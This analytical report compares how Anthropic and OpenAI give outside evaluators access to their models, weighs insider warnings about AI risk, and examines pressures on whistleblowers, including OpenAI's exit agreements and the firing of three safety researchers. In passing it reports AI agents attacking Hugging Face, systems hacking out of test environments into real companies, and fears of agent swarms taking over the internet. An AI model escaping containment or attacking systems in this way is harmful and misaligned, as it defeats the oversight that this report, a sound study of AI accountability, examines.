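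OpenAI falls much further short of giving employee-like access. It chooses which models, tests and records Transluce sees and decides on any request for more. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Its statement is stronger evidence than a rival's complaint, because Transluce has little reason to exaggerate the limits on its access and needs OpenAI's cooperation for a second assessment.

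The signatories asked that redactions to published findings be time-limited and protect only specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's narrow categories for redaction come close to this, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact "other non-public information" from its report, which is a far broader category because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so this ban covers the results that are hardest to get elsewhere.

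Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee says in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This unusual rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means Apollo can't make a claim public on an employee's word alone.

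OpenAI does better on some of the other conditions. It chose four organisations with different skills, and all of Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Transluce can also complain directly to that committee about its access. Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work, and Transluce will list which requests OpenAI declined. A company that planned to withhold information from its assessors would have been unwise to agree to these terms.

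Both companies chose one partner whose independence is doubtful. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. The signatories allow evaluators to be paid if the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but they rule out evaluators with other significant business with the company. A consultancy that sells AI projects has reason to avoid alarming its clients about a leading model, even if no contract rewards it for a favourable result. Anthropic says pooled or government sources should eventually fund evaluation.

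OpenAI's equivalent is Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, but it is an odd choice of independent assessor because OpenAI might one day buy it.

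David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so Anthropic can't punish it by withholding a fee. Personal ties could still influence its judgment, which will be easier to assess once readers can compare its reports on the two companies.

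### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several critics say that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. In NPR, Von Arx compared the evaluators' position to that of an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His dismissal may have biased him, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what such work requires. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, made a similar criticism.

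Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord, which is much easier to satisfy, without mentioning the September pledge. OpenAI similarly redescribed its promise of computing power for safety research in terms that made it easier to keep.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

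The reply about standards is partly right. Anthropic also wrote in September that no standards existed, and the open letter binds nobody. But Anthropic had given METR wider access a month earlier without a standard, and OpenAI didn't need one to know what access its own employees have. The promise that access will deepen is more useful, because outsiders can check it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

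### Where Anthropic also fell short

In its September announcement, Anthropic presented Accenture as an embedded evaluator and said such evaluators have employee-like access. A month later, the company said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, did not yet have the employee-like access the company had described. The gap resembles OpenAI's, but METR's arrangement makes it much less serious.

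Anthropic did not offer METR its present terms from the start either. Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR's bargaining, along with the prospect of bad publicity, may therefore partly explain the terms it got.

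Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for a government that can order changes. METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR there or act on its advice.

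### Other companies and the first findings

Leaders outside Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the idea of embedded evaluators. The open letter links to posts by Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, though Nadella warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceXAI then accepted the weaker duty in the White House Accord, which Microsoft did not sign. The posts don't bind these companies, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies will give evaluators comparable access.

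Google and Meta had already given METR some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Some of what OpenAI announced in November was therefore not new. The additions include longer stays on site and access to training records.

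Little of the new work could have produced results by early December. Transluce's six weeks of work end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months also end in 2027. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic Risk Report by October, but it did so under the tier that requires Anthropic to approve publication.

### What less than three months can show

The chief executives' statements in September gave little reason, on their own, to expect the two companies to act differently. By mid-November Anthropic had given one evaluator most of what it promised, and OpenAI had given four evaluators considerably less. OpenAI's detailed conditions of 22 September were a better guide to its programme than Altman's short public statement, because they included redactions and a delay before publication.

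The comparison can't show that Anthropic's promises are generally more reliable, because the two companies were in different positions. The state investigations and California's lawsuit gave OpenAI's lawyers reason to worry about what evaluators might write down. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year and was preparing to sell shares, when a reputation for openness would be valuable. Either difference could explain part of the gap even if both companies were equally sincere.

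Both companies have also done only the easier part so far. Letting six people into an office takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks. Letting them publish a finding that could delay a release or help a plaintiff would be much harder. Anthropic has made it somewhat harder for itself to interfere, since METR could tell the public if it did. Whether that is enough will become clearer when METR reports something Anthropic would rather keep quiet. Transluce's return in 2027 will test OpenAI's promise of deeper access.

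## What warnings by executives and staff show

Anthropic's employees already have the inside view of the company that METR had to negotiate for. Some employees of AI companies have told the public what they think, and several chief executives have issued warnings. A warning from an insider can make three claims: that the technology is dangerous, that the company is handling it badly, and that the company will behave in a certain way. Readers often accept or reject all three together, although evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

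### One resignation and three claims

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

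The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), but they did not report broken safety rules. The next day, Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was not enough to withstand the pressure on it. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

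Coxon is a good source on what his colleagues believe because he worked with them. His evidence about Anthropic's past conduct slightly favours the company. His view of its future conduct is a forecast based on incentives, which an outsider could also make.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Although they agree about the danger, Coxon calls the company irresponsible, while Hubinger still works there.

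Hubinger's number is a personal estimate. The Next Web reports that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). None of these figures is evidence about whether Anthropic follows its own policy.

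### The main warnings

| Date | Speaker | Claim about the danger | Claim about the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff ("Right to Warn") | Serious, with few details | Confidentiality agreements keep staff quiet |
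| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | The world is "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises | Staff face pressure to set aside what matters most |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, leaving OpenAI | Advertisers could exploit what people tell ChatGPT | OpenAI has stopped asking the questions she joined to help answer |
| 28 July 2026 | 1,134 staff of leading companies ("Pacing the Frontier") | Companies could be close to automating AI research | No company can afford to slow down alone |
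| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acts responsibly |
| 9 September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan for superintelligence |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet | All leading companies should slow their progress |

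In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling later models from the weak ones they had then. The two views are compatible, but anyone who took his signature as a sign that he would soon favour a slowdown would have been wrong for three years.

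The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymous, asked companies not to use agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, according to The Hill. They gave few examples of what they wanted to criticise. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times report that accompanied the letter, and suggested that the agreements might explain the lack of detail.

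Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research, so he was well placed to know how the company made decisions. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes his public resignation letter, in which he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Nobody could have predicted from it that Anthropic would drop its pause commitment about two weeks later.

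Hitzig's warning was more useful to outsiders because she objected to a specific decision, to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had said in 2024 that he would use advertising only as a "last resort". In 2026 he defended it as a way to keep access free.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

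This letter had company support and was not a staff revolt. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Employees risk little by signing something their chief executive supports, and the letter asked governments, not their employers, to act. It is reasonable evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies but weak evidence that any of them would slow down.

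In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic kept releasing models in the following months, so this qualification predicted its behavior better than the essay's title did.

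### Sincerity, marketing and regulation

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings of Amodei's essay that range from a marketing ploy before a share sale to a proposal that is nowhere near enough. These readings lead to different predictions, so the record can partly distinguish between them.

If the warnings were mainly marketing, we would expect companies to stress how powerful their products are and say little about their own failures, and insiders to be calmer in private than in public. Some executive warnings do stress the products' power. Quartz read an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement", and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which describes both a danger and a highly desirable product. His September essay appeared when Anthropic was reportedly planning to sell shares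 as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

Accounts of what staff say in private suggest that the warnings are more than marketing. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers often soften their language for the press, and that he heard the same people express fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Outsiders can't check either account, but Hubinger has publicly admitted that his employer has no plan for its central safety problem, which seems unlikely to attract customers or investors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, Altman has also complained that the industry did a "terrible job" of telling the public about AI's benefits, which suggests he doesn't think fear is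 good for sales.

Marketing therefore explains the staff warnings poorly. It better explains the timing and wording of some executives' warnings, since an executive can be frightened and still choose a convenient time to say so. Anthropic's share prospectus devotes 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including the threat to humanity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. This doesn't help show whether the warnings are marketing, because US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a long list also protects a company if investors later sue.

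Some people also suspect that companies warn of danger to get rules that suit them, for example that a leading company wants regulation only it can afford. Anthropic's 2026 proposal doesn't fit that version well, because it would exempt most small rivals. The Decoder reported that it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and also pass a financial test, such as generating over $500 million from AI. Ojha also points out in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei was already calling for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead.

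Another version of the suspicion, that the company wants rules that leave most decisions to itself, has more support. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately and that later leaked. By his account, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt training, and only one federal court could grant it. The Secretary would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents.

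Wiblin, a critic, accepts that Anthropic had a respectable reason to limit federal power, since parts of the Trump administration were hostile to the company, but he argues that it could then have left the power with the states. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, and Amodei attributed the trouble to communication. In his November essay, unlike in the draft, he writes that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A warning about extinction is compatible with both positions, so a legislator who wants to know which position Anthropic will support would learn more from the next draft.

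### The case for a careful company at the front

Amodei argues that a careful company can do more good by competing than by staying out. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits a tension, because the method works better for the company in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

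If this account is right, Anthropic will stay near the front of AI development and keep releasing models whatever its leaders fear, and rivals will copy some of its safety measures. Both have happened. Altman matched the promise on embedded evaluators, though OpenAI delivered less of it. Nobody knows what rivals would have done without Anthropic, so nobody can say whether the strategy has made AI safer overall.

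Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about late August, accepts in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company's founders were sincere, but argues that their sincerity is part of the problem. Staff who believe their company is more likely than others to do good, he writes, have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. He joined in October 2024, so he must know the earliest part of that history second-hand. The later part is consistent with the changes to Anthropic's pause commitment.

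Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would recognise this and act on it. The promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its condition had been met.

### Why people who believe the danger keep building

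Marks says developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Coxon says many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have but think nobody else will act responsibly.

Hubinger and Coxon could agree exactly on how dangerous AI is and still make opposite choices, because whether an employee should stay depends on whether she raises or lowers the risk, not on how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that her safety work lowers it to 9.9%. She should stay, and she should also stay if she thought her work lowered the chance from 50% to 49.9%. If she decided that she also added 0.2 points of risk by strengthening her employer and so speeding up the race, she should leave in either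 case.

The same is true of companies, so a chief executive's frightening estimate of the risk is weak evidence of whether he will stop. This argument is also easy to misjudge, because the people weighing it are usually well paid to reach a particular conclusion. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

Some researchers also have a technical reason to keep building AI. Marks writes that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. On this view, making AI safe requires more capable AI. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI; his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states would build AI first if others paused.

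OpenAI showed how little a warning can restrain a company in the short run. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in early September that racing towards self-improving AI was risky, and he favoured voluntary steps to slow down. The same week, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The company paused later in September, after a breakout.

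### What insiders have said about company conduct

Most insider warnings are too general to check. A few make factual claims about what a company did, and those claims have proved reasonably accurate.

Marks wrote that AI systems from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such incidents weeks earlier, so the claim is confirmed, but Marks was drawing attention to facts that were already public. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power was more informative, and other people later supported it.

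Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Kokotajlo's statement is weaker evidence than a first-hand account because he was reporting what colleagues believed about another company.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July 2026 over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before leaving, he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent management a 25-page alternative. Google replied that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That reply doesn't contradict Turner's claim that the limits aren't binding, which gives some reason to believe him, but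 only the contract's unpublished text would settle the question.

Landymore reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist, accused OpenAI in an internal message of turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging work critical of AI's economic effects. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing which papers the team proposed and which ones managers stopped.

Nobody has shown any of these claims to be false, but there are only a few of them, and journalists are more likely to repeat the ones that sound credible. The claims that were later confirmed were about things that leave records or that several employees saw.

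Insiders have a weaker record on forecasts. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Coxon was optimistic that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable, but by late November no company had publicly promised to slow down.

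### Who speaks, and who has no reason to

People who leave can speak more freely, and some give up money to do it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first equity after six. He still held equity in OpenAI, whose value his posts could only harm, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. He was therefore very unlikely to be promoting either company. That doesn't make him better informed, and four months is a short time to see how a company handles a hard decision.

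People who resign can have other motives. Landymore observes that public resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for a new employer. That description fits Sharma and Coxon poorly, since Sharma said he hoped to take a poetry degree and Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they know the problem well but also have a professional interest in others thinking it important. Coxon and Zarkesh did not have safety jobs, which makes their agreement about the danger more persuasive. Staff who stay risk more by criticising their employer than by warning about AI in general. This may be why 6 of the 13 signatories of "Right to Warn", which accused companies of silencing people, were anonymous, compared with 267 of the 1,134 first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", which the companies supported (akrolsmir, *Pacing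 the Frontier*, 2026).

People who think the danger is exaggerated are harder to count. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies were still optimistic about steering the technology without harm to society or large job losses. Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but that was in 2015. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to Astra by announcing that "AGI has arrived". He was expressing enthusiasm rather than arguing that the risk is small, and he had a financial interest in AI because Nvidia sells the chips.

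Public statements overstate how alarmed the average employee is, because employees who think the risk is negligible have no reason to resign over it or organise a letter, and newspapers are unlikely to report that they kept working. Resignations can also change the companies. If the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, each departure leaves slightly fewer people who might object to the next risky decision, and those who remain will agree more easily.

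## Whistleblowing and the pressures on insiders to stay silent

An employee who finds a safety problem at an AI company will usually tell a manager first. If the manager fixes it, the public may never hear of it. If not, the employee can go to senior executives, the board, a regulator or a journalist, usually at growing personal risk. Anyone who treats a lack of public complaints as a sign that a company is keeping its word assumes that an employee who knew of a problem would have reported it outside the company despite that risk.

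### Where a concern can stop

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, documented six people at AI and other large technology companies who spoke out under their own names. It found that all six had tried internal channels first. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was building for China, and then resigned.

Managers and executives may ignore a warning because they have a deadline. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers complained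 that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter about its security.

A board can overrule executives, but employees need a safe way to reach it. At OpenAI, the people who knew most about Sam Altman's conduct worked for him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry into his conduct, which ended with his return to the board in March 2024, gave staff no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

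The law often fails to help insiders who speak out, because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

Employees who go to the press also risk an investigation. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to check news stories based on leaks against these records and identify who had seen the information. AIWI still found 16 cases in about a year in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, six of them at OpenAI and five at xAI. The counts depend partly on which companies reporters have contacts in, so they don't show that these two companies behave worst.

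In all six named cases, AIWI found that the company changed something afterwards. These cases probably make speaking out look more effective than it is, because AIWI selected them from more than 70 and a complaint that achieved nothing leaves less to document. People who speak out can lose their careers. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

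### What silence is worth

Suppose that 50 people know about a serious problem and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking publicly. The chance that all 50 stay silent is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 64%. If each person's chance falls to 0.5%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 22%.

Silence should therefore reassure an outsider much more if each person has a 2% chance of speaking up about a problem than if each has a 0.5% chance. If the outsider initially puts the probability of a problem at 50% and assumes that nobody ever raises a false alarm, silence should lower that estimate to 27% in the first case and only to 44% in the second.

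These figures assume that the 50 people decide independently, but colleagues sign the same contracts, fear the same managers and watch what happens to each other. Suppose a shared pressure silences everyone half the time, and each person has a 4% chance of speaking the other half. Each person's average chance of speaking is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of them speaks is only 44%. Each person may also hold back in the hope that a colleague who knows more or has less to lose will speak first. Once someone does, others may find it easier to speak, as the 13 signatories of "Right to Warn" presumably did.

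Secrecy also makes whistleblowing less likely. If only five people know of a problem and each has a 2% chance of speaking, the chance that anyone does is below 10%. Companies have good commercial reasons to restrict knowledge of model designs, but the restriction means that outsiders can infer very little from silence about those designs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth according to AIWI. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, more than 500 former employees were already bound by such agreements.

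Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024 and wrote that they forbade people to reveal that the agreements existed. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the clause should not have been in any document, that he hadn't known about it and that he was embarrassed.

Vox then published company documents that made Altman's ignorance harder to believe. In April 2023 he had signed papers for the entity that managed employees' equity, and these papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity. Other senior executives had signed exit papers that contained the threat. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. But Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said staff had noticed the problem about a month before the news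 broke, so someone in authority already knew.

Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it was releasing them from it, unless their agreement was mutual, meaning that it also restrained the company. AIWI says that only five people have publicly confirmed their release. The actual number may be higher, because most people have no reason to announce it, but outsiders can't tell which former employees still have mutual agreements.

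OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the clause did no harm, because the company had no need to enforce it against people who stayed silent for fear of losing their equity. Before May 2024, outsiders could easily have taken the silence of most former employees to mean that they had few complaints. Since OpenAI released former employees from the clause, silence from people who leave has been somewhat more informative, though confidentiality agreements still limit what they can disclose.

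OpenAI also gave way only after the press reported the agreements. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection when he refused.

### Meta and *Careless People*

Meta has openly enforced a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed when she left in 2017. In March 2025, at Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her memoir *Careless People* and disparaging the company. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, but the arbitrator ruled on the contract and did not decide whether the book was accurate.

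The order didn't bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, and her book became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

The memoir is mostly about how Facebook was run, not AI safety, but Meta's AI staff could see what the company was willing to do to a former colleague. By enforcing the agreement, Meta probably drew more attention to her claims. OpenAI's clause attracted almost no attention while it was in effect, so it may have kept more information from the public than Meta's arbitration did.

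### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or about OpenAI's conduct.

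*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and later helped write a similar one. He says he shared that version with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. METR also contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, talked to him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

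On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

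The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three add that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI published its main reply on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full. The company said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, the company added that the three had violated policies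 more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Korbak used it with Greenblatt and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| The executive's email | Wang says she asked for her old access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |
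| Confidential information | They never shared it outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information |
| Reason for dismissal | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them it was their contact with outside safety groups; all three suspect a pretext | Breaches of policy, not safety concerns |

Both sides agree about the Signal chats and Wang's access to the inbox, but OpenAI says neither fully explains its decision. It has not publicly identified the information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm resulted. Korbak says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company gave him no details either and put nothing in writing.

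A company with good reasons for its actions might stay vague to protect its staff's privacy or avoid a lawsuit, but a company that wanted to remove critics might use the same words. OpenAI's statement therefore does little to help an outsider tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI's history gives some reason for suspicion. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male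 employee, which she denies.

But people who often discuss safety with outsiders also have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules, and a large company will dismiss some critics for genuine misconduct. Both explanations could be true if the researchers broke a rule but OpenAI would have forgiven a less troublesome employee for it. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal in the same way.

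In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired researchers for doing so. OpenAI had signed the White House Accord two days before the reported firings. The argument depends on the researchers' account of why they were fired, which OpenAI disputes, saying their misconduct went beyond sharing information with evaluators.

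The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and METR was among the evaluators it announced in November. On 29 October the House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They set a deadline of 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

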